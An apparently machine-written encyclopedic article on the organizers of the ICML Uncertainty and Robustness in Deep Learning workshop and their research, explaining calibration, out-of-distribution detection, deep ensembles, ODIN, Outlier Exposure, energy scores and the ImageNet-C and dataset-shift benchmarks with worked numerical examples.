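# Organizers of the Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning workshop and their research programs

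## The workshop, its organizers and the problems they studied

The Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning workshop (UDL) was a one-day meeting held in 2019, 2020 and 2021 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest conferences in its field. It focused on a weakness of deep neural networks, the layered statistical models behind most current AI. These networks can be highly confident when they are wrong, especially on data unlike their training examples. The organizers came from universities and company laboratories, and several of them developed methods and tests that became standard in this area.

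The ICML (2019) workshop page illustrated the problem with a network that classifies handwritten digits and may assign high confidence to pictures of cats. The page also named self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as applications where good estimates of uncertainty matter a great deal. The organizers used the cat example again in 2020 and 2021.

### Confidence and calibration

A digit classifier produces ten scores for each picture, one per digit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all ten. Suppose a cat picture gives the digit 8 a score of 6 and every other digit a score of 0. The probability of an 8 is then e^6 / (e^6 + 9), or about 98%. Because the ten probabilities add up to 100% for any picture, the network cannot output "none of these". The closest it can come is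 10% on each digit, and training on digits alone does not train it to produce that output for a cat.

Predictive uncertainty is how unsure a model is of an output, as expressed in these probabilities. It is very low when the model gives a single digit a probability of 98%, and high when the model splits the probability evenly between 4 and 9. Researchers usually take the largest probability as the model's confidence.

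A network's predictions can be uncertain for several reasons. UAI's *Workshops* (2018), which describes a forerunner of the UDL workshop, mentions limited training data, poor generalization to data from outside the training distribution, and data that are "fundamentally noisy". These problems have different remedies. If a network's training set had no 7s with a crossbar, its predictions for them may be uncertain, but a few hundred examples would probably fix that. A scrawl halfway between a 4 and a 9 stays ambiguous however many digits are in the training set.

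Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, and it determines whether the stated confidence can be trusted. If a classifier labels 1,000 digits with 80% confidence each and 800 of the labels are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 650 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts predictions into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a classifier makes 600 predictions at 95% confidence and gets 540 right (90%), then makes 400 at 70% confidence and gets 240 right (60%). The gaps are 5 and 10 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points.

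A classifier can have a low ECE without being useful. On a set with equal numbers of every digit, a program that ignores the picture and puts 10% on each digit is perfectly calibrated, since it is right one time in ten. Researchers therefore also use proper scoring rules, which are scores for probabilistic predictions whose expected value is best when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. One such rule is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, where lower is better. The program that ignores the picture scores 2.30 every time, while a calibrated classifier that puts 90% on one digit and splits the rest evenly averages about 0.54, even though both have an ECE of zero.

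### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

All of these figures describe performance on a particular dataset, and data change. Dataset shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. For the digit reader, a cheaper scanner, smudged ink or a new country's handwriting could cause it. The pictures still show digits, so each still has a correct label. The cat is a more extreme case. It is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one unlike the training data, and like many such inputs it belongs to none of the known classes.

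A digit classifier stays accurate under shift if it still reads a smudged 7 as a 7. If smudges make errors more common, its confidence on the smudged 7 should be lower to reflect the higher chance of a mistake. It should flag an image of a cat as unfamiliar instead of labeling it as a digit.

A classifier can do well at one of these tasks and poorly at another. For example, one classifier's accuracy might fall from 99% on clean digits to 70% on smudged ones, while its average confidence also falls to 70%. It would be less accurate after the shift, but users could still tell from its probabilities roughly how far to rely on it. Another classifier might stay 97% accurate on smudged digits but label the cat an 8 with 98% confidence.

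Calibration cannot solve the cat problem, even in principle, because no digit is the right answer. The confidence should be zero, but the largest of ten probabilities that add up to 100% is always at least 10%. OOD detection therefore needs a score for how unfamiliar an input is and a threshold for flagging or refusing it. The score can be as simple as low confidence. A stricter threshold rejects more cats but also more genuine digits.

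To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar digits receive confidences of 99%, 95% and 70%, and two OOD cats receive 98% and 60%. The cat has the lower confidence in four of the six possible cat-digit pairs, so the AUROC is 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

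The similar terms make the tasks harder to tell apart. Papers on "OOD generalization" are about accuracy on shifted inputs that still have correct labels, while papers on "OOD detection" are mostly about recognizing inputs that belong to none of the model's classes. The organizers did not always separate the two. Their 2019 description gave the detection of OOD examples as an instance of robustness to changes in the input. *Practical Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, a 2020 tutorial by Tran, Lakshminarayanan and Snoek, two of whom were organizers, distinguishes more clearly between understanding when a model should not make a prediction and making the model more robust to natural changes in the data.

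### The organizers, 2018 to 2021

The workshop's forerunner, "Uncertainty in Deep Learning", took place on August 10, 2018 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI). UAI lists its organizers as Andrew Wilson of Cornell, Balaji Lakshminarayanan of DeepMind, Dustin Tran of Columbia and Google, and Matt Hoffman of Google. The topics leaned toward Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities to the possible values of a network's internal settings. Robustness to distribution shift was one of the nine topics.

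In 2019 the workshop moved to ICML, "Robustness" became part of its title, and four of the five organizers were new. The call for papers from ICML (2019) lists Sharon Yixuan Li of Facebook AI, Lakshminarayanan, Dan Hendrycks of the University of California, Berkeley, Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, and Justin Gilmer of Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Hendrycks was a PhD student during all three meetings. Li was about to leave industry, and the workshop's website already listed her next post, an assistant professorship at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Lakshminarayanan was still at DeepMind, then a separate laboratory from Google Brain under the same parent company.

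Accounts of when the series began differ slightly. A biography in *Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, accompanying a lecture by Lakshminarayanan, Tran and Snoek, dates the series from 2018. In *Sharon Li*, Li calls herself program chair and founding organizer of the 2019 and 2020 workshops. The rosters fit Li's account better, since Lakshminarayanan was the only organizer from the UAI workshop who stayed on, though the subject clearly continued.

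In 2020 the workshop moved online, and Jasper Snoek of Google Brain replaced Gilmer as an organizer. The *Call for Papers* that Lakshminarayanan (2020) posted in March lists Li, Hendrycks, Snoek, Dietterich and Lakshminarayanan as organizers, and so does the final program in ICML's *Workshops*. Gilmer was a keynote speaker that year. Lakshminarayanan had by then moved from DeepMind to Google Brain, so he and Snoek worked in the same group.

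Silvia Chiappa of DeepMind and Sebastian Nowozin of Microsoft Research joined the organizers for the last meeting, which was also held online, on July 23, 2021. The ICML (2021) workshop page lists them with the five organizers of 2020, including Li, who was by then an assistant professor at Wisconsin. Four of the seven organizers were from company laboratories and three were from universities. Li had given the opening remarks at the first two UDL meetings, but Lakshminarayanan gave them in 2021, according to the schedule in *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* by Lakshminarayanan, Hendrycks and colleagues. Li's own page lists her as a co-organizer for that year.

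### What each of them brought

Lakshminarayanan came from probabilistic deep learning. The lecture biography credits him with work on deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, and on AugMix. It presents both as methods for calibration under dataset shift. He also contributed to work showing that generative models do not always detect inputs that differ from their training data, even though they learn what that data looks like.

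Snoek had a similar background. *Jasper Snoek* describes his PhD at Toronto, his postdoctoral fellowships there and at Harvard, and his machine learning startup, Whetlab, which Twitter bought in 2015. His research combined Bayesian methods with deep learning.

According to the World Economic Forum's *Dan Hendrycks*, Hendrycks created the main baseline for OOD detection, a simple method that later detectors had to beat, and ImageNet-C, which tests how well image classifiers handle damaged pictures. Li worked on methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. She finished a PhD at Cornell in 2017 and was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford before becoming a professor.

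Dietterich was by far the most senior member. He had joined Oregon State in 1985 and was the founding president of the International Machine Learning Society, which runs ICML. He approached the cat problem from anomaly detection, which people also use to find broken sensors and new kinds of attack on computers. On his page, *Thomas G. Dietterich*, he writes that anomaly detection matters for machine learning because an input very different from the training data forces a model to extrapolate, and its performance may suffer. The page also links to his hypotheses about how anomaly detection in deep learning differs from anomaly detection on tables of measured features. If the two do differ, older methods may need changes to work with neural networks.

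Gilmer was interested in robustness, including robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered to cause a mistake. His talk abstract in Berkeley Deep Learning's *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* proposes that progress against such attacks should go together with progress on ordinary image damage. It recommends that people who design defenses consider also testing them on benchmarks such as ImageNet-C. This broadens the first task, because a model that resists attacks but fails on foggy images is still not dependable.

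### Where they work in 2026

Li has stayed closest to the workshop's questions, though she now studies them in large language models. She is an associate professor at Wisconsin and was a program chair of ICML 2026. She describes her current work as estimating uncertainty in systems where several models act together, detecting hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and deception, and improving the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. A hallucination loosely resembles the digit classifier's confident misreading of the cat, but a language model can be wrong in any sentence it writes, not just in a choice among ten labels.

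Thomas G. Dietterich is Distinguished Professor Emeritus at Oregon State University and no longer takes students. The university lists his current research topics as robust AI, robust systems of humans and AI together, and applications in sustainability. One of his continuing aims is to build AI systems that "know their own limitations". He has also moderated machine learning submissions to the preprint server arXiv since 2007. In 2024, Oregon State announced that he would receive the Award for Research Excellence of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which 23 other people had received since 1985.

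The public record is thinner for the two Google researchers. In *Balaji Lakshminarayanan*, Lakshminarayanan describes himself as a research scientist at Google Brain working on uncertainty estimation and OOD robustness, and Snoek's Google profile lists him at Google Brain in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Both descriptions are out of date, because Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind in 2023. They are still good evidence of what the two men worked on, but weaker evidence of their exact posts in 2026. Snoek's later papers, listed in ML Anthology's *Snoek, Jasper*, include a 2024 study of language models that learn from their own solutions to problems and a 2025 paper on Bayesian optimization, which uses a model's uncertainty to decide what to try next.

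Hendrycks has moved furthest from image classifiers. He finished his PhD at Berkeley and is executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. According to its *Research Projects*, the center concentrates its research on severe risks to society as a whole and avoids work that makes a model safer only by making it more capable in general. Much of his public role now concerns policy. On a panel in November 2026, he called for a pause in training the most advanced AI models, Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*. Max Hodak, a neurotechnology entrepreneur on the same panel, objected that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

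## Experiments that introduced new methods: deep ensembles and out-of-distribution detectors

Between 2016 and 2020, four of the workshop's organizers published methods to address two weaknesses of classifiers: they are often overconfident, and they have no way to reject inputs that belong to none of their classes, such as a picture of a cat given to a digit classifier. Most of the experiments used small images and networks that are tiny by 2026 standards, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The ideas behind the methods and the objections to them have stayed relevant longer.

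### Deep ensembles

Training starts from random internal settings, so two networks with the same design and data end up slightly different. They tend to agree on inputs that resemble their training examples but can disagree on others. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) used that disagreement to estimate predictive uncertainty.

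The deep ensembles method uses a proper scoring rule as the training objective. Most classifiers already do this, because they are usually trained to minimize negative log-likelihood. Adversarial training, an optional step, adds a copy of each training example, altered slightly in a direction likely to increase the loss. One then trains several networks independently (five by default), each from its own random initialization and with the data in its own random order. The ensemble's prediction is the unweighted average of their probabilities.

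Every network in a deep ensemble trains on the whole dataset. Older ensemble methods often made their members differ by giving each one a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their results worse, and that random initial weights and shuffling the data produced enough variety.

Suppose two members classify a smudged digit, and one gives the label 8 a probability of 0.99 while the other gives it 0.30. The ensemble's probability is (0.99 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.645, so the disagreement makes the ensemble much less confident than the first network. If both had given 0.99, the average would also be 0.99, so an ensemble doesn't protect against a mistake that all its members share.

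An ensemble is guaranteed to do at least as well on this score as its members do on average, because of the way the logarithm curves. If the digit really is an 8, the two members' negative logarithms are 0.01 and 1.20, which average 0.61, while the ensemble's is only 0.44. The guarantee holds even when averaging makes calibration worse, so a better score does not prove that the stated confidence has become more trustworthy.

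For numerical predictions, each network outputs a mean and a variance. If two networks predict 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 12 with a variance of 5. Of that variance, 1 is the average of the networks' variances and represents noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty). The other 4 is the variance of their means and represents epistemic uncertainty, which more data could reduce.

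### The challenge to Bayesian networks

In 2016, the leading approach to estimating uncertainty was Bayesian. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over its parameters and updates it using the training data. The exact calculation is infeasible for neural networks, so researchers approximate it, and the quality of the uncertainty estimates depends on both the approximation and the prior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argued that these networks were also often harder to implement and slower to train than ordinary ones. If averaging ordinary networks worked as well, much of that extra effort would be hard to justify.

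One of their main comparisons was with Monte Carlo dropout, a low-compute approximation that randomly switches off parts of a single network at prediction time and averages several runs. On ten datasets with numerical targets, deep ensembles had the best average negative log-likelihood on eight and were almost level on the other two, though some of the gaps were within the margin of error. But the ensembles' predicted values had the lowest typical error on only two of the ten. The researchers thought this was probably because their training objective rewards good variances as well as good means.

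They also tested ensembles on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Top-1 error is the share of photographs for which the model's most probable label is wrong.

| Networks in the ensemble | Top-1 error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

On ImageNet, increasing the ensemble from one network to five cut the error by 3.1 percentage points, while going from five to ten cut it by only another 0.4. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to train and run as one network, so there is little reason to go much further. The researchers lacked the computing power to run rival methods on ImageNet, so the results show that larger ensembles beat smaller ones, but not that ensembles beat Bayesian networks.

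The test closest to the cat problem gave printed letters to networks trained on handwritten digits. Ideally, a network given a letter spreads its probability evenly across the digits. As the number of networks grew, the ensemble's probabilities for letters spread out much faster than those from Monte Carlo dropout, which still put nearly all the probability on one digit for some letters. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and averaging cannot fix a mistake they share.

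Hoffmann and Elster (2021) later weakened the contrast with Bayesian methods by showing, in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, that a deep ensemble is itself a crude Bayesian approximation under certain assumptions. Each trained network provides one locally most probable set of parameter values, and the ensemble puts all the probability on those few points. Replacing each point with a narrow bell curve increases the epistemic uncertainty, which sometimes made the estimates more reliable in their numerical examples.

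### Do ensembles still work when networks are large?

The workshop itself accepted a paper with a more serious objection in 2021, *Deep Ensemble Uncertainty Fails as Network Width Increases*, in which Schut, Hu, Yang and Gal also offered an explanation and a fix. Wider networks, which have more units in each layer, are often more accurate, so a user who widens a model for accuracy could lose the uncertainty estimates that motivated the ensemble.

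*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2025) analyzes a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. Once each member has more than enough parameters to fit its data, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. Finite ensembles quickly come close to a single model with the same total number of parameters. Disagreement among the members then measures how the predictions would change if the model had more capacity, rather than how likely they are to be wrong. Practical deep networks also learn their earlier layers, so the proof does not establish these results for them.

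*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports similar evidence from graph neural networks, which process data made of connected items, such as molecules. The ensemble members hardly disagreed, so the epistemic part of the uncertainty fell almost to zero. Ensembles still improved the negative log-likelihood a little, but mostly by making the predictions more accurate.

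*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a review from July 2026, still calls deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" and cites independent benchmarks in which they beat approximate Bayesian methods. It also reports that their apparent lead narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated. Someone limited to one network may therefore get part of the benefit by calibrating its confidence on data held out from training.

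### Maximum softmax probability

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used the classifier's largest softmax probability as a detection score. The method requires no retraining or extra data.

They tested the score by training a classifier on one dataset and measuring how well the score separated new pictures of the same kind from pictures in another dataset. The AUROC was 96% for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, when the unfamiliar inputs were pictures of scenes and random noise. It was 90% for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 85% for a classifier trained on handwritten digits when the unfamiliar inputs were printed letters.

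The digit classifier gave the letters an average confidence of 92% and random noise 91%. These values are far too high as probabilities of being correct, since neither kind of input contains digits. Confidence still worked fairly well for detecting these inputs because real digits usually received even higher confidence. AUROC depends only on the ranking of the inputs, so a poorly calibrated classifier can be a decent detector.

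Performance dropped when the unfamiliar data resembled the familiar data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* text, the AUROC was 80% on tweets but only 61% on blog posts. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes its method as a baseline that was still "nontrivial to surpass". Hendrycks and Li co-wrote the survey, so this is partly their own assessment.

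### ODIN

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, Li's first detector, which changes the softmax score in two ways. It divides the network's outputs by a number called the temperature, often as high as 1,000, before applying softmax. It also changes every pixel very slightly in the direction that raises the largest probability. This tends to raise the score more for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between their scores.

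Temperature can change which of two images ranks as more familiar. The earlier cat picture, with an output of 6 for the digit 8 and 0 for the rest, has a confidence of 98%. An untidy 4 might have an output of 12 for the label 4, 9 for the label 9 and 0 for the rest, for a confidence of 95%. Plain softmax would flag the genuine digit before the cat. At a temperature of 1,000, all the probabilities are close to 10%, and the ranking of the two images depends almost entirely on how far each one's top output is above the average of its ten outputs. That gap is 9.9 for the 4 and 5.4 for the cat, so the digit now ranks as more familiar.

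With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and cropped Tiny ImageNet photographs as the unfamiliar data, ODIN raised the AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pictures, the share of unfamiliar pictures wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. The gain depended heavily on the network. With a different network design, the AUROC on the same two datasets rose only from 92.9% to 94.2%.

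For each unfamiliar dataset, Liang and colleagues used 1,000 images to choose the temperature and the size of the nudge, then tested the detector on the rest. They reported that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little, but their main results still came from a detector tuned on samples of the data it was meant to detect, which a deployed system might not have.

### Outlier Exposure

A more direct idea is to train the classifier on unfamiliar pictures. Liang and colleagues had dismissed it because the variety of such pictures is unlimited, but Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) found in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* that a diverse sample was enough. Their method keeps the ordinary objective for familiar pictures and adds a term for outliers, which is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. The digit classifier, for example, would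 be trained to assign each digit a probability of 10% whenever it received a picture of something else.

For CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of images from the web. The researchers removed the CIFAR images from it, kept the training outliers separate from the test sets, and did not adjust the method for each test set. Average AUROC across several kinds of unfamiliar images rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers could also detect emojis, which suggests that the training generalized to quite different images.

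When the researchers used pictures distorted with noise as the outliers, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. The method therefore needs a broad collection of realistic data, which is easy to find for photographs but may be harder to find for data such as rare medical scans.

### The energy score

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) returned to classifiers that need no retraining. Its starting point was that softmax discards information. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between a classifier's outputs, so adding the same number to every output leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a classifier with two classes, for example, the outputs (12, 2) and (2, −8) both give the first class a probability of 99.995%, because the two outputs differ by 10 in each case.

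The energy score keeps the overall level of the outputs. It is the negative of their log-sum-exp, which is found by raising e to the power of each output, adding the results and taking the logarithm. The log-sum-exp is almost exactly 12 for the first pair and 2 for the second. High energy marks an input as unfamiliar. In one real case, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a photograph from its own dataset a confidence of 1.00 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while the log-sum-exp values were 11.19 and 7.11.

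Energy is used because it should reflect how common an input is in the training data, but ordinary training does not guarantee this. Adding the same number to all the outputs for a picture changes neither its probabilities nor its training loss, so the loss does not determine the outputs' overall level. Experiments are needed to show whether familiar pictures actually get higher outputs.

Across six unfamiliar datasets, the energy score raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and plain softmax did better on textures and house numbers. The improvement was much larger at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pictures, where the share of unfamiliar pictures wrongly accepted fell from 51% to 33%. Liu and colleagues also trained a version with outliers, adding penalties that push familiar and unfamiliar pictures toward different energy levels. It reached an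 AUROC of 98.9%, compared with 98.3% for Outlier Exposure on the same tests.

### What one pair of datasets cannot show

All four papers report results for CIFAR-10, which makes their figures look comparable.

| Paper | Unfamiliar pictures | AUROC, softmax baseline | AUROC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | Scenes and noise | 96% | (the baseline itself) |
| Liang and colleagues | Cropped Tiny ImageNet | 95.3% | 99.1% |
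| Hendrycks and colleagues | Average of several sets | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, no retraining | Average of six sets | 90.9% | 91.9% |

The same baseline scores between 89% and 96%, depending on the network and the unfamiliar pictures, so the last column doesn't show which detector is best. A result on one pair of datasets shows that a detector can tell those two apart, perhaps because one has blurrier pictures or different colors. It is weak evidence of how well the detector would recognize other kinds of unfamiliar input, which a deployed system has to handle.

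Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues tested this directly in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, a paper at the 2021 workshop. They used one network design and 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and in their main comparison they did not tune any detector on unfamiliar examples. Besides softmax and ODIN, they included the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input is from the nearest class average in the network's internal representation. It beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 pairs, but on only 3 when they cut the training data to a tenth.

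They also built two toy examples to show why no ranking of detectors can hold everywhere. In the first, two familiar classes form clusters on a plane, with a straight boundary between them, and the unfamiliar points are far from both the clusters and the boundary. A simple classifier's confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so it is more confident about the unfamiliar points than about any familiar one. Softmax has an AUROC of 0%, while a detector based on distance to the training points has 100%. In the second, the unfamiliar points are close to the boundary, and so are a few stray familiar points. Softmax reaches 100% and the distance detector only 32.5%, which is worse than guessing.

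Tajwar and colleagues concluded that the general problem is too broad and that researchers should look for narrower settings in which methods perform consistently. Their results are still consistent with real earlier progress, since ODIN beat plain softmax on 14 of the 16 pairs with full training data and on 13 with reduced data. The results are much stronger evidence against a single best method for all cases than against the claim that one can usually improve on the baseline.

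By 2025 the criticism had become more fundamental, as the title *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* indicates. A digit classifier learns to tell digits apart, which does not require learning what makes something a digit. It can therefore give low confidence to a familiar but ambiguous 4 and high confidence to a cat whose curled tail resembles an 8. A better formula applied to the same outputs may help in many cases, but it cannot recover a distinction that the network never learned.

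### From unfamiliar pictures to false statements

Scores, thresholds and AUROC also apply to detecting hallucinations in language models, which Li now studies. Here the detector must flag false answers instead of unfamiliar pictures. Unfamiliarity is not a good enough score for this, because a language model can give the wrong date for an event that its training text covers at length, and it can correctly summarize a document unlike anything in that text.

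The other half of the 2016 baseline paper is a closer precedent. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the largest softmax probability to predict which familiar pictures a classifier would get wrong, with an AUROC of 97% for handwritten digits, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100. This is harder with language, because a model assigns probabilities to pieces of text and not to facts. If it splits its probability among five correct ways to phrase an answer, each phrasing will look uncertain even though all five have the same meaning.

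## Benchmarks that compared many models under dataset shift

Several of the workshop's organizers also built benchmarks that test many models on the same changes in the data, to make methods easier to compare. Most of these benchmarks use shifted inputs that still have a correct label, so they measure accuracy and calibration rather than the ability to reject inputs that belong to none of the model's classes.

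### ImageNet-C

The best known of these benchmarks is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 common corruptions to ImageNet's test photographs. These are ordinary kinds of image damage rather than changes chosen by an adversary.

| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
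| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption type has five severities, which gives 75 versions of the test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions that were not in its training data. In earlier experiments, training on one kind of blur had not prepared a network for other kinds. The benchmark provides four extra types for tuning, including spatter and speckle noise.

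Mean corruption error (mCE) combines the 75 error rates into one number. Some corruptions are harder than others (fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does), so the formula compares each network with AlexNet, an older network. For each corruption type, it divides the sum of the network's error rates at the five severities by the same sum for AlexNet. If a network's error rates in fog are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and AlexNet's are 60%, 70%, 80%, 92% and 98%, the network's corruption error for fog is 2.5 / 4.0 = 62.5%. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, so it measures a network's errors relative to AlexNet's, not the share of pictures it gets wrong.

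A network can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on all pictures, damaged or not. Relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting each network's error on clean pictures before dividing. If the clean error in the example is 20% for the newer network and 44% for AlexNet, the totals fall to 1.5 and 1.8, and the ratio rises to 83%.

| Network | Error on clean pictures | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
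| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on damaged pictures, but its accuracy dropped slightly more than AlexNet's when pictures were damaged. Its advantage came from being better at recognizing objects in general. DenseNet-121, however, was less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean pictures but more accurate on damaged ones. Larger networks tended to gain more in robustness than in accuracy on clean pictures.

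A companion test, ImageNet-P, uses short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. When the picture's scale changed, a ResNet-18 predicted different labels for neighboring frames 15.6% of the time.

### Calibration under the same corruptions

ImageNet-C measures only whether a model predicts the right label. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) used the benchmark's corruptions to test whether a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. The team included Lakshminarayanan, Snoek and Nowozin, who have all been organizers of the workshop at some point.

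They applied 16 corruption types at five severities to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, giving 80 shifted versions of each. They also tested models on rotated and displaced handwritten digits, newsgroup posts on topics absent from the training data, and 37 million online advertising records in which they replaced a growing share of the category values at random.

One of the methods was temperature scaling, which uses a softmax temperature, as ODIN does, but sets it to the value that gives the best probabilities on held-out data. This changes the model's confidence but never its predicted label. Another method was variational inference, which approximates a Bayesian neural network. The deep ensembles had ten members.

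The table gives the ECE in percentage points. The median and upper quartile are for the 80 corrupted versions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Variational inference | 6.4 | 18.7 | not reported | not reported |
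| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling worked well while the data stayed close to the original. Its lower-quartile ECE on CIFAR-10 was 2.2 points, compared with 3.1 for the ensemble. But a temperature that suits clean images leaves confidence too high once accuracy drops, and the ECE grew quickly as the shift became stronger. On the advertising data, temperature scaling did slightly worse than the ordinary network, with a median Brier score of 0.391 against 0.385. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule based on squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome, so lower is better.

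Ensembles had the clearest advantage under strong shift. On CIFAR-10, dropout matched ensembles at the median but was much worse at the upper quartile. Ensembles were also the most accurate method on both image datasets. About five members gave most of the benefit, as in the original ensemble experiments, though adding more, up to 50, still helped a little.

Ensembles did not always perform best. On the advertising data they had the best median Brier score (0.366), but their median ECE of 10.0 points was no better than an ordinary network's 9.7 and was worse than dropout's 8.5. On handwritten digits, variational inference was the least accurate method before any shift but performed best by a wide margin after a large shift. However, it did poorly on the advertising data, and the researchers found it difficult to get working on ImageNet at all, so a ranking of methods on handwritten digits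 is a poor guide to their performance on other data.

In a further test, classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria were given a mix of DNA sequences from those classes and 60 unfamiliar ones. Even with the ensemble, the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

### Can one larger network replace an ensemble?

An ensemble has more parameters than any of its members, so its advantage might come from its size. To check, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) in their CIFAR-10 networks. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the original ones under medium and strong shift.

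Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found instead, in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, that a single larger network can match an ensemble under dataset shift. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks (94.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10) with one larger network (94.28%). On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with the same classes, the ensemble scored 86.10% and the larger network 86.26%. Both tended to improve on a single ResNet-18 for the same pictures, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

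Abe and colleagues found the same pattern in many more networks. When they plotted performance on familiar data against performance on shifted data, ensembles followed the same trend as single networks for accuracy, negative log-likelihood and Brier score.

They also questioned the usual explanation for why ensembles work. An ensemble's members disagree more on shifted pictures, but each member also becomes less certain. Among pictures with the same average uncertainty per member, disagreement was almost the same for familiar and shifted data, so it added little information about whether a picture was unfamiliar.

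The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the filters in a small network and found that it still did not match the ensemble. Abe and colleagues picked single networks that already matched ensembles on familiar data, and found that they still did under shift. The first study was also a fairly weak test of size, because doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of parameters, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many as one member.

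Researchers still disagree about whether averaging separate networks provides a kind of robustness that one network cannot have. Most of the evidence from Abe and colleagues suggests that it does not, although ensembles had a somewhat lower calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10.1 than expected from the trend for single networks. Their study also concentrated on natural shifts, whereas the image results of Ovadia and colleagues came from artificially corrupted images. The question may matter little to someone building a classifier. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve performance, because training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

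### Uncertainty Baselines

In comparisons like these, a new method can look better than an old one merely because its inventors spent more time tuning it. Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) noted in *Uncertainty Baselines* that later reviews often find a simpler method works best once everyone follows the same procedure. They responded with a code library, which Lakshminarayanan and Snoek helped to write.

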